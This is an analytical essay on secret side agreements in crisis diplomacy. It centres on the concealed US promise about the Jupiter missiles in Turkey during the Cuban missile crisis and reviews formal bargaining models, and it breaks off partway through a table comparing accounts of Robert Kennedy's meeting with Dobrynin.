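# Secret side agreements in great-power crises, and what they suggest for US–China diplomacy on AI

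## What a secret side agreement is

In October 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. The United States publicly promised not to invade the island and secretly promised to remove its own nuclear missiles from Turkey. *Negotiating an Age of Conquest* (Brewer, 2026) lists the bargain among the negotiations that prevented a catastrophe. For years people knew only the public part of the deal, in which Moscow got little.

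A secret side agreement is a concession or promise that forms part of a settlement and that the governments involved withhold from the public, a legislature, allies or parts of their own administrations. The promise about Turkey is the best-known example. People have long disagreed about whether this kind of secrecy helps. It may prevent a war by letting a leader make a concession that would be ruinous to make in public. But it may also leave behind a promise that few people know about, that nobody can check and that the next government sees no reason to honour. The United States and China now face a version of this choice over the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), the sale of the chips it runs on, and what each government should tell the other when an AI system goes badly wrong.

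### Crises, assurances and back channels

Crisis bargaining is negotiation between states under a serious risk of war, when neither is sure what the other would fight for rather than concede. This willingness to fight is called resolve. A government that concedes may seem to lack resolve, so how it concedes can matter nearly as much as what it concedes.

Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's 1977 book on international crises, as summarised in *Back Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John, 2016), compares public and private threats and concessions. A public threat is believable and satisfies opinion at home, but it is hard to withdraw, and two governments trading public threats can push each other towards war. A private threat is deniable and less frightening. Public concessions are hard to take back, and each one makes the next more difficult. A private concession lets negotiators try out terms before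 committing to them, but they lose the leverage that a public commitment would give them, even if the concession stays secret.

A private assurance is a promise of restraint or future action that one government gives another out of public view, in writing or orally. The political scientist Charles Lipson, in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), counts something as a genuine agreement only if it involves reciprocal promises or actions. By that test, if a government volunteers an assurance to calm a rival, the assurance becomes a side agreement only when the rival promises or does something in return. In practice, the two governments may disagree about whether there was an exchange, and each may have reasons to remember it differently.

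A back channel is a line of communication between governments that bypasses the usual diplomats and that few people know about. As President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger used one to negotiate with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, while the State Department and the Soviet Foreign Ministry held separate talks. According to Wanis-St. John, Kissinger gave his reasons as pressure from Congress, indiscipline in the bureaucracy and leaks. Governments can use a back channel to make threats, ask questions or sound each other out as well as to make promises, and they can make secret promises through an ordinary embassy just as well.

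### What governments hide, and from whom

Governments can hide that talks took place, that someone made a promise, or the terms of a promise everyone knows about. They hide only some of these more often than the phrase "secret diplomacy" suggests.

Secret talks can produce a public agreement. Brewer recounts that in 1782, when negotiations among the United States, France and Britain stalled over boundaries, the American and British negotiators turned to direct secret talks. These led to the Treaty of Paris of 1783, which ended the American Revolutionary War. It is also common for everybody to know that the parties are meeting while nobody outside knows their positions. The scholar Mikhail Troitskiy calls such talks semi-secret and thinks they are treacherous, according to *Secrecy and Mediation in the Russo‑Ukrainian War*, an account of his talk by the Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program.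 His example is the Alaska meeting of August 2025. American leaders hailed progress afterward and predicted a summit between Russia and Ukraine, but the Kremlin soon ruled one out for the near term. Troitskiy argues that a party can easily shift its position back and forth when nobody outside knows what it was. That seems right, but we can only guess whether publishing the positions would have held Moscow to anything.

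The Israeli scholar Aharon Klieman found that back-channel talks end in a public agreement, a public agreement with a secret side agreement attached, or an accord whose very existence stays hidden. A secret side agreement misleads people in a way that a wholly secret accord does not, because they read the published settlement and believe that they know all the terms. They may then draw lessons about which side backed down, and why, from a document that omits some of the concessions.

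Secrecy is milder when only an agreement's terms are hidden. Before 1914, other Europeans knew that Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy had an alliance but did not have its text. They could still allow for the alliance in their plans, and a member of parliament could ask to see the text.

The philosopher Sissela Bok defined keeping a secret as deliberately blocking information from reaching a particular person. In a crisis, the adversary often shares the secret. Richard Walton and Robert McKersie noticed the same pattern in their 1965 study of labour negotiations, which Wanis-St. John also reviews. Union and company bargainers sometimes supplemented the main contract with spoken or written agreements that they hid from the people they represented.

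It matters who those outsiders are. The public may lose only the chance to object, but a legislature may also control the money or the vote that the promise needs. Brewer argues that American officials who leave Congress and the public out of early talks often produce the backlash they were trying to avoid. Parts of the government may also have to act on a promise they have never heard of. In an early Cold War case that Lipson describes, Washington wanted Western Europe to join its embargo on exports to the Soviet bloc. The European governments reluctantly agreed, but insisted on secrecy because the embargo was so unpopular at home. Congress, unaware that they were cooperating, passed a law in 1951 to cut off aid to allies that failed to cooperate. The State Department had tried to reassure Congress quietly, but hard-line members took the reassurance for a manoeuvre.

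Allies who do not know about a secret side agreement may misread the settlement and base their own plans on that misreading. Secrecy can also defeat the purpose of a promise that is meant to deter a rival. Lipson points out that the secret treaties between Britain and France before the First World War could not deter Germany, because Germany did not know about them.

The state whose interests the others trade away is in the worst position. In August 1939, the foreign ministers of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union signed a secret protocol dividing Eastern Europe between the two powers. The countries they divided had no say, and went on to lose territory or independence. An argument for hiding a concession from an excitable press does not obviously justify hiding it from the people it will harm.

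### Secret agreements and informal ones

The Cuban promise was both secret and informal, but secrecy and informality are different things. Lipson calls an agreement informal if it lacks a state's fullest endorsement, which is normally the ratification of a treaty. How informal it is depends on the seniority of the officials who make the promise and on its form, which can be a long signed document, an exchange of notes, a joint communiqué or a spoken bargain.

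Many informal agreements are public. Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which had sixty pages of detailed provisions and prominent commitments on human rights, but they specified in the text that it was not eligible for registration as a treaty. The oil exporters' cartel OPEC keeps its production quotas informal so that members can change them quickly. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) draws on two databases that together contain more than 3,000 non-binding American agreements, so such agreements are routine. A secret agreement can also be formal, as the protocol of 1939 was.

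Lipson gives four reasons why governments choose informal agreements. They may want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, avoid ratification, keep the freedom to renegotiate, or reach agreement fast. Only the first two have much to do with secrecy. He finds different reasons for different parts of the Cuban settlement. In his account, the public part was put in letters rather than a treaty because the governments were in a hurry, while the American side would state the part about Turkey only orally because it was politically embarrassing.

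No court can enforce a treaty the way a domestic court enforces a contract, and Lipson thinks lawyers mislead when they call treaties binding. By signing a treaty, a government publicly stakes its reputation on keeping its word. A government tempted to break an agreement weighs the immediate gain against the future benefits it would lose and the damage to its reputation. Governments give less weight to the future when they face the prospect of war, so promises of every kind are least dependable when a crisis is at its worst. Secrecy further weakens the incentive to keep a promise, because fewer people can witness a breach. But the government that received the promise will still know, and that may be enough if the two governments expect to deal with each other again.

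Lipson lists other drawbacks. A hidden agreement reveals little about how committed either side is, and it binds successor governments poorly. If it comes out, it looks like deception. The parties may also come to understand it differently. In 1906, Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, worried that the entente an earlier government had made with France had led the French to expect British support in a war. If Britain disappointed them, Grey wrote, "the French will never forgive us."

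These problems are worst with spoken promises. The listener cannot easily tell whether the speaker has the authority to make them, someone must eventually turn them into written orders, and either side can later deny or embellish them. For unstated bargains, Lipson suggests looking at how one side reacts when the other departs from the supposed terms. If it complains of betrayal, and is not merely surprised, there was probably an understanding. This test is useful but can mislead, because a government can also complain, sincerely or not, about the breach of a promise it never received.

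### Wilson and the diplomats

The dispute over whether governments should make secret agreements goes back to the First World War. After the Russian revolution, Leon Trotsky published the tsarist government's secret treaties. They showed that the Allies had promised Russia control of Constantinople, and what they had offered Italy to enter the war. Their publication embarrassed the Allies. Willis notes in *Secret Diplomacy in a Democracy* that many people came to regard secret diplomacy as a basic cause of the war.

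On 8 January 1918, President Woodrow Wilson declared in his *Fourteen Points Speech to Congress* (Wilson, 1918) that the day of "secret covenants entered into in the interest of particular governments" was over. His first point called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". Wilson was motivated by competition as well as principle. The Society for Historians of American Foreign Relations, in *Woodrow Wilson's 14 Points, 1918*, observes that he risked being eclipsed by Lenin's rival programme for the postwar world.

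Wilson did not mean "openly arrived at" to forbid confidential talks, although the phrase, read literally, would. *Secret Diplomacy* (1918), in the New Zealand newspaper the *Dominion*, reported that by June he was telling the Senate that governments should negotiate without undue publicity and publish the treaties when complete. In October his envoy in Europe, Edward House, cabled home a fuller interpretation by the journalists Frank Cobb and Walter Lippmann, in *The Special Representative (House) to the Secretary of State*. They said delicate negotiations could stay confidential, but nothing said in them would bind anyone unless it appeared in the published agreement. They reasoned that nations cannot take on obligations "in matters of which they are ignorant".

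At first, the French and British leaders, Georges Clemenceau and David Lloyd George, would not accept even the narrower version. They told House that they could not promise never to make a private or secret agreement, because such understandings were the foundation of European diplomacy. House answered that talks could remain confidential and only the resulting treaties had to be public.

Later defenders of professional diplomacy mostly argued for keeping talks private. In *Diplomacy*, the former British diplomat Harold Nicolson blamed the public's anxiety on a confusion between policy and negotiation. He thought a cabinet should decide policy with the approval of elected representatives and leave negotiation to experienced professionals. In remarks that a newspaper summarised in October 1939 (*Foreign Policy*, Papers Past archive), he said that open methods arouse passions that make agreement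 unlikely, but admitted that secret ones may commit a country to undertakings without its knowledge. The American theorist Hans Morgenthau wrote more bluntly of the "vice of publicity", by which he meant that diplomats with an audience take positions they cannot later abandon.

These are good arguments for negotiating in private. They are much weaker as arguments for a secret side agreement, which keeps part of the result secret after the negotiations end. A defender of the Cuban promise would also have to argue that publishing the terms would itself have wrecked the settlement or made it worthless.

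Wilson's side won formal rules against secret treaties. Article 18 of the League of Nations Covenant and Article 102 of the United Nations Charter provided for the registration of agreements, and under the Charter a state cannot rely on an unregistered one before the International Court of Justice. Lipson believes that these rules, along with the growth of legislative oversight, virtually ended secret treaties among democracies, though any that stayed secret would not be counted. Informal agreements took their place. A democratic government that wants to keep a commitment secret now usually makes it in a conversation or an unratified note, so the promise has the weaknesses of informality as well as those of secrecy.

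### What to look for in each case

Hidden promises from Cuba in 1962 to the present differ in many ways, but five facts do most of the work in deciding whether the secrecy helped:

- Whom did the negotiators exclude, and did those people have a vote, a veto or only an opinion?
- Could the other side see for itself whether the promise was good? Satellites and inspectors can confirm that missiles have left a base. A pledge about intentions may leave nothing to look at.
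- Who had to carry it out? A president can order some things done quietly. Others need money from a legislature, the consent of an ally, or the work of officials who would have to learn the reason.
- What did exposure do, if it came? A leak within the week can undo a settlement, while the opening of an archive thirty years later mostly changes what people think they learned from it.
- Did the promise outlast the leaders who made it? A successor who has never heard of a promise can keep it only by accident.

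## Why hiding a concession can settle a crisis or prevent a settlement

A government that is bluffing will say it means to fight, just as a serious one would, so the country being threatened has to tell the two apart. Theorists of crisis bargaining have mostly argued that a serious leader should make the threat in public. Their reasoning also helps explain why a leader may be able to concede only in secret.

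### Public threats and the price of retreat

The standard account is the political scientist James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Fearon treats a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give up first. At every moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate. Each leader knows how damaging war would be for their own country but can only guess how damaging it would be for the other. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, the political harm from publicly making a threat or promise and then going back on it. These costs rise as the public confrontation continues.

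A leader who would rather give way than fight should therefore do so early, while retreat does little political damage at home. Retreat would do more damage to a leader who is still escalating after two weeks, so the adversary can conclude that this leader is more likely to fight than it first thought. Fearon found that once a crisis has begun, publicly known military strength has no direct effect on who backs down. He also found that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, which led him to expect democracies to signal their intentions more clearly than dictatorships. Other scholars doubt that democracies have this advantage, because a dictator may have colleagues who can punish a humiliation just as voters can.

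This works only if the public notices the threat and would punish a leader for abandoning it, and the adversary knows this. Snyder and Diesing also saw a danger in public threats. Once both leaders have made threats they would be punished for abandoning, neither can easily compromise.

Public threats also change politics in the country that receives them. *A Preference for War* (Trager 2024) finds that people judge settlements partly by whether they seem fair, so a leader is sometimes most popular when the two sides split the disputed good equally. Belligerent language from a foreign leader makes a compromise look imposed and pushes the leader it targets towards war. Terms that were acceptable can therefore become unacceptable once a foreign president demands them on television.

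Public threats may have a deeper limit. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, a formal paper from 2021, considers settlements that are guaranteed to avoid war. In such settlements, audience costs cannot make the terms depend on what each leader privately knows about their own willingness to fight. They only change how the gains and losses are distributed at home. If that is right, a public threat can reveal resolve only where some risk of war remains, and that is a lot to risk for information.

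### Why a weak private threat can be enough

In Fearon's model, a domestic audience punishes a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) adds a second domestic audience, in the threatened country, which may punish its own leader for giving in.

The game has two players, a challenger who wants something and a target who has it. The challenger can do nothing, threaten in public or threaten in private. A threatened target concedes or refuses, and if it refuses, the challenger must fight or back down. After a public threat, a challenger who backs down incurs audience costs. So does a target who concedes, because the target's public has seen its leader give in to a foreign leader. After a private threat, neither leader incurs these costs.

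A simple model of the target's decision shows why this matters. Suppose the target thinks the challenger will fight with probability *r*, and that it would lose *W* in a war. If it concedes, it loses *c* on the disputed issue, plus *a* in humiliation if the threat was public. The target should give in to a private threat when *rW* is greater than *c*, but to a public one only when *rW* is greater than *c + a*. Going public raises *r*, because a bluffer now has more to lose, but it also raises the *r* needed to make the target concede. A private threat that the target only half believes may therefore be enough, and it then works as well as a public threat that the target believes completely.

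A target can believe a private threat even though a bluffer loses nothing by making one, because a challenger who really would fight also has a reason to keep the threat private. That challenger would rather have the concession than the war, and a public demand might force the target to refuse. Since both kinds of challenger make private threats, the target learns little from receiving one. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) summarises the result: the private threat neither raises the target's estimate of the chance that the challenger will fight nor reduces it to zero.

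The mechanism therefore works only if the target already thinks war is fairly likely and the public punishes its leader more for yielding to a threat than for losing what was conceded. Secrecy can hide why a leader made a concession even when the public can see what was lost.

Kurizaki's historical example is the dispute over the Alaska–Canada boundary, in which Britain still acted for Canada. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt privately told British leaders that he would use force to hold the disputed strip if a joint tribunal did not rule in his favor. The one British judge then voted with the Americans. Canada's loss was public, and the two Canadian members refused to sign the award, but Britain could point to a legal decision and did not have to say that it had yielded to a threat.

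A private threat can sometimes convey more than Kurizaki's model allows. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered, privately and very delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. No German leader had publicly staked his reputation on this, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. Trager's explanation is that a threatened state can do more than concede or refuse. It can also arm, find new allies or strike first. A government that is not fully committed to its threat will not want to provoke these responses, so the other side has some reason to take the threat seriously.

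By the same reasoning, a government fully determined to fight may keep quiet about it to catch its opponent unprepared, even when saying so would have produced a concession and prevented the war.

Private talks also convey more information when the two sides disagree about more than one issue. In the model in Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2010), a government's words alone cannot make the other side more likely to concede if there is only one issue. With two issues, the government can admit that one is not worth a war, which makes its firmness about the other believable. In a numerical example, the listener at first thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the speaker would fight over the first issue, and becomes certain that the speaker would after hearing that only the first matters. Saying that both matter raises the estimated chance of war, if the listener does not concede both,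 from 36 to 69 per cent.

Trager treats the Cuban missile crisis as a negotiation over three issues: the Soviet missiles in Cuba, the American missiles in Turkey and the American pledge not to invade Cuba. Conceding one issue need not look like general weakness if it shows the other side where a state will stand firm. But a domestic audience may still see it as weakness, which is one more reason to decide in private which issues to concede.

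### Why anyone would believe a secret promise

A threat that works never has to be carried out, but a promise still has to be kept after the crisis ends. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, another formal study, finds threats widely useful because there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat can win better terms within that range. Promises are needed less often, only when war would follow without them. In those crises, avoiding war depends on whether the other side believes the promise.

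*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of making a commitment believable. Leaders can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer at home if they break their word, or sink costs, by spending money upfront on something like mobilising troops. A secret promise seems to do neither, since the public doesn't know about it and making it requires no spending. Governments keep making secret promises to enemies, and sometimes act on them, even though on this view such promises should be worthless.

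Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argues that a leader's secret reassurance to an enemy can be credible when the leader faces strong domestic opposition to any dealings with that enemy. The enemy could do serious damage by revealing the conversation, and the leader cannot control whether it does. Yarhi-Milo calls this danger "autonomous risk". A leader with no real interest in better relations would have little reason to run it, so the enemy can treat the approach as evidence of good intentions, even though the assurances themselves are easy to give. Yarhi-Milo applies the theory to Richard Nixon's secret assurances to the Chinese leadership in 1972 and to the secret talks between Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization that produced the 1993 Oslo accord.

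The theory applies only when a leader faces significant domestic opposition. A leader whom nobody at home can hurt loses nothing if the other side reveals a secret concession, so secrecy does not make that leader's promises more credible.

It also seems better at explaining why a leader is sincere when making a promise than why they would keep it later. Exposure hurts the leader for having made the promise, whether or not they honour it. To deter a breach, the other government must keep the secret while the promise holds and release it if the leader cheats, and the leader must expect it to do so. But releasing the secret hurts that government too. Disclosure may bring down the one person willing to deal with it, and the government has to admit to its own people what it accepted, and perhaps what it gave in return. The threat also weakens once the leader has left office, because there is less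 to damage and a successor from the other party may welcome the disclosure.

Robert Kennedy handed back a Soviet letter recording the promise about Turkey because it was written proof. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, he told the Soviet ambassador that if the letter surfaced, it could do irreparable harm to his own career. Returning it lowered that risk but, by Yarhi-Milo's logic, also gave the Soviets less reason to believe him.

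Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, find another reason for trust in the difficulty of hiding hostile plans. If a government speaks warmly to a rival while preparing to exploit it, its ministries, soldiers and diplomats have to communicate to make the plan and carry it out, and outsiders may notice. The government can reduce that risk by telling fewer people and watching its own staff, but the plan gets worse when people who ought to coordinate cannot talk. A hostile government that acts friendly therefore has to accept a risk of exposure or a worse plan, while a benign one does not. The absence of hostile signs is real evidence of a rival's intentions when its internal communications are hard to conceal, but much weaker evidence when concealment is easy.

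Yoder and Spaniel illustrate this with German attempts at reassurance in July 1914, when Berlin had already privately promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia. Their model is about hidden hostility and doesn't directly cover hidden concessions, but it suggests which secret promises are easiest to trust. A secret promise not to invade is easier to trust because preparing an invasion takes many thousands of people, even if only half a dozen know of the promise. A promise to stop a small clandestine programme is much harder to trust, because the few people who know of it may be the same ones who would break it.

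### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. One leader, the giver, is deciding whether to make a concession. Refusing brings a 0.4 chance of a war in which the giver would lose 20, an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8. The giver would lose only 2 from the concession itself, but making it publicly would add 9 in political damage. The total loss from a public concession is therefore 11, so the giver refuses and risks war.

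Now suppose the giver makes the same concession secretly. With probability *p* the secret comes out, and the giver loses 14 from the exposure, more than the 9 for an open concession because it looks deceitful as well as weak. The expected loss is 2 + 14*p*. The giver agrees if this is less than 8, so *p* must be below 6/14, or about 0.43.

The receiver gains 5 if the giver keeps the promise and nothing otherwise. If the receiver thinks the probability of this is *q*, its expected gain is 5*q*. It needs an expected gain of at least 4 to make up for what it gives up in return, so *q* must be at least 0.8. The deal therefore requires that the secret will probably hold and that the receiver is fairly sure the giver will keep the promise.

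Secrecy can turn a refusal into an agreement only when the chance of war is between 0.1 and 0.55. At 0.6, refusing would bring an expected loss of 12, so the giver would accept even a public concession and lose 11. Secrecy might spare the leader some embarrassment, but it would not be what prevented the war. Below 0.1, the expected loss from refusing would be less than 2, so the giver would not concede even in perfect secrecy. Near the bottom of the range, secrecy has to be very good. At a 0.2 chance of war, *p* must be below about 0.14.

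If the harm the giver would suffer from exposure rises from 14 to 20, the giver can tolerate only a 0.3 chance of discovery. But Yarhi-Milo's argument implies that the receiver should then trust the giver more, since the giver is running a greater risk. The most convincing secret concessions may therefore be so dangerous that a prudent leader will not agree to them.

The probability of exposure depends partly on what the promise requires. If a legislature has to vote on the concession, *p* is effectively 1 and the loss from the secret version is 16, which is worse than conceding openly. Even when the executive can deliver the concession alone, somebody may talk. According to Tufts University's account of Troitskiy's talk, early secrecy can widen the range of terms the parties are able to consider, but when secrets are kept too long, audiences feel blindsided, ratification can fail, and people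 leak true or false stories to disrupt the talks.

A leak does not always do harm. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) compares private back channels with public pledges in a model of two groups that repeatedly misjudge each other. If audiences can agree to forgive the other side after a single success leaks out, public pledges do better because they bring the groups to a lasting peace sooner. Otherwise, private channels are preferable because they make conflict less likely to start and do not prolong stalemates. In the example, the 14 depends on the public as well as on the secret, so a more forgiving public would make concealment less necessary.

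On the giver's side, the example counts only the leader's own losses, and the 9 in political damage may reflect a reasonable public judgement that the concession is a bad one. The example also leaves out any ally whose security the giver is trading away. The receiver has an audience too, and secrecy that protects the giver's leader can make the receiver's leader look like the loser. A leader who can show people at home what they won may find it easier to give something up, so a concession worth 5 in secret might be worth much more in public.

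### Acts that reassure and reveal

To raise *q*, the giver can do something the receiver can see, such as withdrawing troops, dismantling a base or releasing a prisoner, but other people can usually see it too. The newsletter article *Veiled Vows and Bargaining Blunders* describes the same problem in secret alliances. Stationing soldiers on an ally's territory would greatly deepen an alliance but also reveal it. Secret alliances therefore tend to stay shallow, and the allies find it hard to reassure each other.

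The table adds some further illustrative values for *p* and *q* to the example.

| What the giver offers | Chance of exposure (*p*) | Receiver's trust (*q*) | Giver's expected cost (must be below 8) | Receiver's expected gain (must be at least 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| A visible act | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| A visible act with an innocent public explanation | 0.3 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 4.5 |

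The receiver rejects a deal backed only by words, and the giver rejects one that requires a visible act. Each would accept the other's preferred terms if those terms did not change the odds, but the same act changes the odds for both, so the crisis continues. The deal in the third row works because the giver can explain the act in a way that satisfies outsiders.

*Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis 2026) studies explanations of this kind. In its model, a leader can pursue a popular goal by an open action, a secret one or both. The audience, which could be voters, a legislature or foreign allies, likes the goal but objects to the secret means. It sees the open action and the result, but only sometimes discovers the secret action. When a leader gets exactly what they wanted without visible effort, though, the audience wonders whether it was luck or secret action.

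The paper's answer depends on how likely secret actions are to be discovered. When discovery is very likely, leaders avoid secret action, and people can attribute an unexplained success to luck. As discovery becomes less likely, leaders take more chances and audiences grow more suspicious, until they punish leaders for an unexplained success even without evidence of secret action. A leader then benefits from adding an open action that they privately expect to achieve nothing, because it gives people another explanation for the success. The open action increases suspicion at first, because it draws attention to the issue, and reduces it only once there is a success to explain.

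The main case in Joseph and Malis is the CIA's covert overthrow of Guatemala's president, Jacobo Arbenz, in 1954. Frank Wisner, a senior CIA official, warned beforehand that "a strong circumstantial case could be as effective as actual evidentiary material". The United States publicized its embargoes and diplomatic protests, and officials afterwards cited these as the American contribution. Two years later, a historian reviewed the published investigations, found little to implicate American officials in the plot, and gave much of the credit to Washington's open diplomacy.

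Their account of Australia's oil negotiations with East Timor shows the limits of such protection. Australian intelligence had bugged the Timorese negotiators' offices and knew the least they would accept. Australia hired expensive lawyers, stalled, and worked towards its final position over several weeks so that the result would look like the product of hard bargaining. This kept people from guessing at the bugging from the outcome, but it couldn't protect against a whistleblower who already knew.

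When a concession is kept secret, the public wants the crisis to end but would object to the trade that ends it. A cover story works if the public can believe that something else ended the crisis, and if there is another plausible reason for the visible part of the bargain. Joseph and Malis note that the Kennedy administration could point to its public pledge not to invade Cuba, and that it waited five months before removing the missiles from Turkey and removed others from Italy at the same time.

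The giver's explanation for the act has to mislead everyone except the receiver, who must still recognise the act as the promised concession. Delay makes this harder because, although the public is less likely to connect a later act with the crisis, the receiver has usually done its part already and has only the giver's word during the months it waits. In that period, *q* is back near the level that words alone could support.

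## How the secret missile exchange over Cuba was made

Historians can follow the Cuban exchange more closely than most secret bargains because both an American and a Soviet record of the decisive conversation survive. The two records contradict each other on whether there was a deal. The Americans who knew the secret also denied it for more than twenty-five years, so it matters when each of them wrote and for whom.

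The missiles in Turkey were Jupiters, intermediate-range nuclear weapons that the United States had placed there under a NATO decision. A squadron of 15 became operational in March 1962, according to Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023). American officials thought the missiles had little military value and had tried to remove them in 1961, but Turkey refused.

American officials discussed trading away the Jupiter missiles before the Soviet Union asked for it. On 20 October, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised President Kennedy that a blockade of Cuba would probably work only if Washington accepted the withdrawal of its own missiles from southern Europe, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume XI*. On 22 October, Kennedy told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that he would negotiate over the Jupiters only after the Soviets had agreed to take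 their missiles out of Cuba. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) adds that on 23 October Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer, reported hearing of a Jupiter trade from people close to the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy. But when Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later that day, neither man recorded any mention of the Jupiters. The intermediaries may have garbled the message.

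### Khrushchev's two letters

A messenger brought a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 on the afternoon of Friday 26 October. According to a note on the copy headed *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the translation went to the White House at 9:15 that evening Washington time, roughly half a day later.

The *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962) contains the full text, which is long, emotional and vague about what Khrushchev was offering. He insisted that the weapons in Cuba were defensive and compared the crisis to a rope that both men were pulling tighter. He proposed that the Soviet Union promise to ship no more arms and that the United States declare it would not invade Cuba or support anyone else who meant to. After that, he wrote, "the necessity for the presence of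 our military specialists in Cuba would disappear," but he did not say that he would remove the missiles.

The Americans read this as an offer to remove the missiles partly because they had heard similar terms elsewhere that day. U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, had suggested to Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, that the Soviets might dismantle the missile sites in exchange for a guarantee of Cuba's territory. A Soviet intelligence officer in Washington had suggested much the same to a television journalist, John Scali. Dorn and Pauk (2009), in *Unsung Mediator*, trace Thant's version to a speech the Cuban president gave at the United Nations on 8 October. They also report that other historians have suggested Moscow planted the idea with Thant.

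On Saturday morning, Kennedy was meeting with the ExComm, his committee of senior advisers for the crisis, when he received a news report that Khrushchev was now offering to withdraw his weapons if the United States withdrew its rockets from Turkey. History News Network's *The Trollope Ploy Myth Lives On* describes how Kennedy guessed, correctly, that there might be a second letter from Khrushchev.

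This letter was public, and its terms were much more precise. In the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, Khrushchev offered to remove the weapons that Washington called offensive if the United States removed its "analogous" ones from Turkey. Moscow would pledge before the Security Council not to invade Turkey, and Washington would make the same pledge about Cuba. United Nations inspectors would check the withdrawals on the spot if Cuba and Turkey let them in, and everything would be finished within a month. Khrushchev argued that the two cases were alike, since Cuba was ninety miles from the American coast and Soviet and Turkish sentries could see each other across the border.

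Khrushchev's demand was harder to grant because he had made it in public. Kennedy thought the exchange was reasonable and told the ExComm that to any "rational man, it will look like a very fair trade". But Turkey quickly rejected it, and many of his advisers objected to any link between the two sets of missiles. If Kennedy accepted now, he would seem to be giving up an ally's missiles because Moscow had demanded it.

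That same day, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended a massive air strike on Cuba within two days, followed by an invasion. The committee then learned that fire from Cuba had brought down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft and killed its pilot. The advisers decided to answer Friday's letter and leave Turkey out of the reply. The *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962), sent at 8:05 p.m. and released to the press, told Khrushchev that the first steps must be to stop work on the bases and make the weapons inoperable "under effective United Nations arrangements".

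### The meeting that the rest of the committee did not know about

After the ExComm session, Kennedy took a few advisers into his office to decide what his brother should add when he gave the letter to Dobrynin. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later described the discussion in a memoir excerpted by the National Security Archive. Rusk proposed telling Khrushchev that there could be no deal over the Turkish missiles, but that the president was determined to remove them and would do so once the crisis was over. The others quickly agreed, and also agreed that nobody outside the room should know and that any Soviet reference to the assurance would void it.

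Bundy gave two reasons for the secrecy. A public bargain struck under pressure would seem to come at Turkey's expense. And after listening to the ExComm all day, those in the room knew that some of their colleagues would regard even a private assurance as the betrayal of an ally. So they kept the secret from people who were still advising the president on whether to go to war, including Vice President Lyndon Johnson.

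Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, remembered that the promise had another purpose. Kennedy saw that Khrushchev would find it easier to retreat if he could tell his colleagues in the Soviet leadership that the missiles were coming out of Turkey. On this account, the promise was also meant for those colleagues, so Khrushchev had to be free to tell them about it.

The number of people in the room is uncertain. Bundy named nine: the Kennedy brothers, Rusk, McNamara, Sorensen, himself, the senior officials George Ball and Roswell Gilpatric, and Llewellyn Thompson, who advised on the Soviet Union. Sorensen spoke of six, and Rusk listed five. Historians have generally accepted Bundy's list.

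### What Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin

Robert Kennedy telephoned Dobrynin at about 7:15 p.m. and met him alone at the Justice Department half an hour later. Dobrynin reported to Moscow that night (*Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, 1962).

In Dobrynin's version, Robert Kennedy said that the military wanted to shoot back if anyone fired on American aircraft, and that the government was prepared, in the extreme case, to bomb the missile bases. Moscow would then surely retaliate somewhere in Europe, and millions of Americans and Russians might die. He offered to end the blockade and give assurances against an invasion. Dobrynin asked about the American missiles in Turkey. Kennedy replied that if they were the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. The problem was saying so in public, because NATO had decided to put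 the missiles there and a unilateral announcement would tear the alliance apart. Withdrawing them would take at least four or five months under NATO's procedures. He added that only two or three people in Washington knew of this besides himself and his brother, far fewer than the nine in Bundy's account. He asked for an answer the next day and called this "a request, and not an ultimatum".

Robert Kennedy's own record of the meeting is very different. His *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962) is dated 30 October, three days after the meeting. He wrote that when Dobrynin raised Turkey, he answered that "there could be no quid pro quo" and that the matter was for NATO to decide. In the next sentence, which somebody crossed out by hand, he said he was sure the matter could be resolved satisfactorily if some time passed, and that "per your instructions" he had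 mentioned four or five months. Without that sentence, the memo records only a refusal. It also contains no condition of secrecy, since on its face there was nothing to keep secret.

Memoirs and later testimony fall between these two records:

| Account | What it contains about the promise | Timetable | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobrynin's cable, 27 October 1962 | The president is ready to agree on removal | At least four or five months | No public statement; very few people know |
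| Robert Kennedy's memo, 30 October 1962 | No deal; a matter for NATO | Four or five months, crossed out | None |
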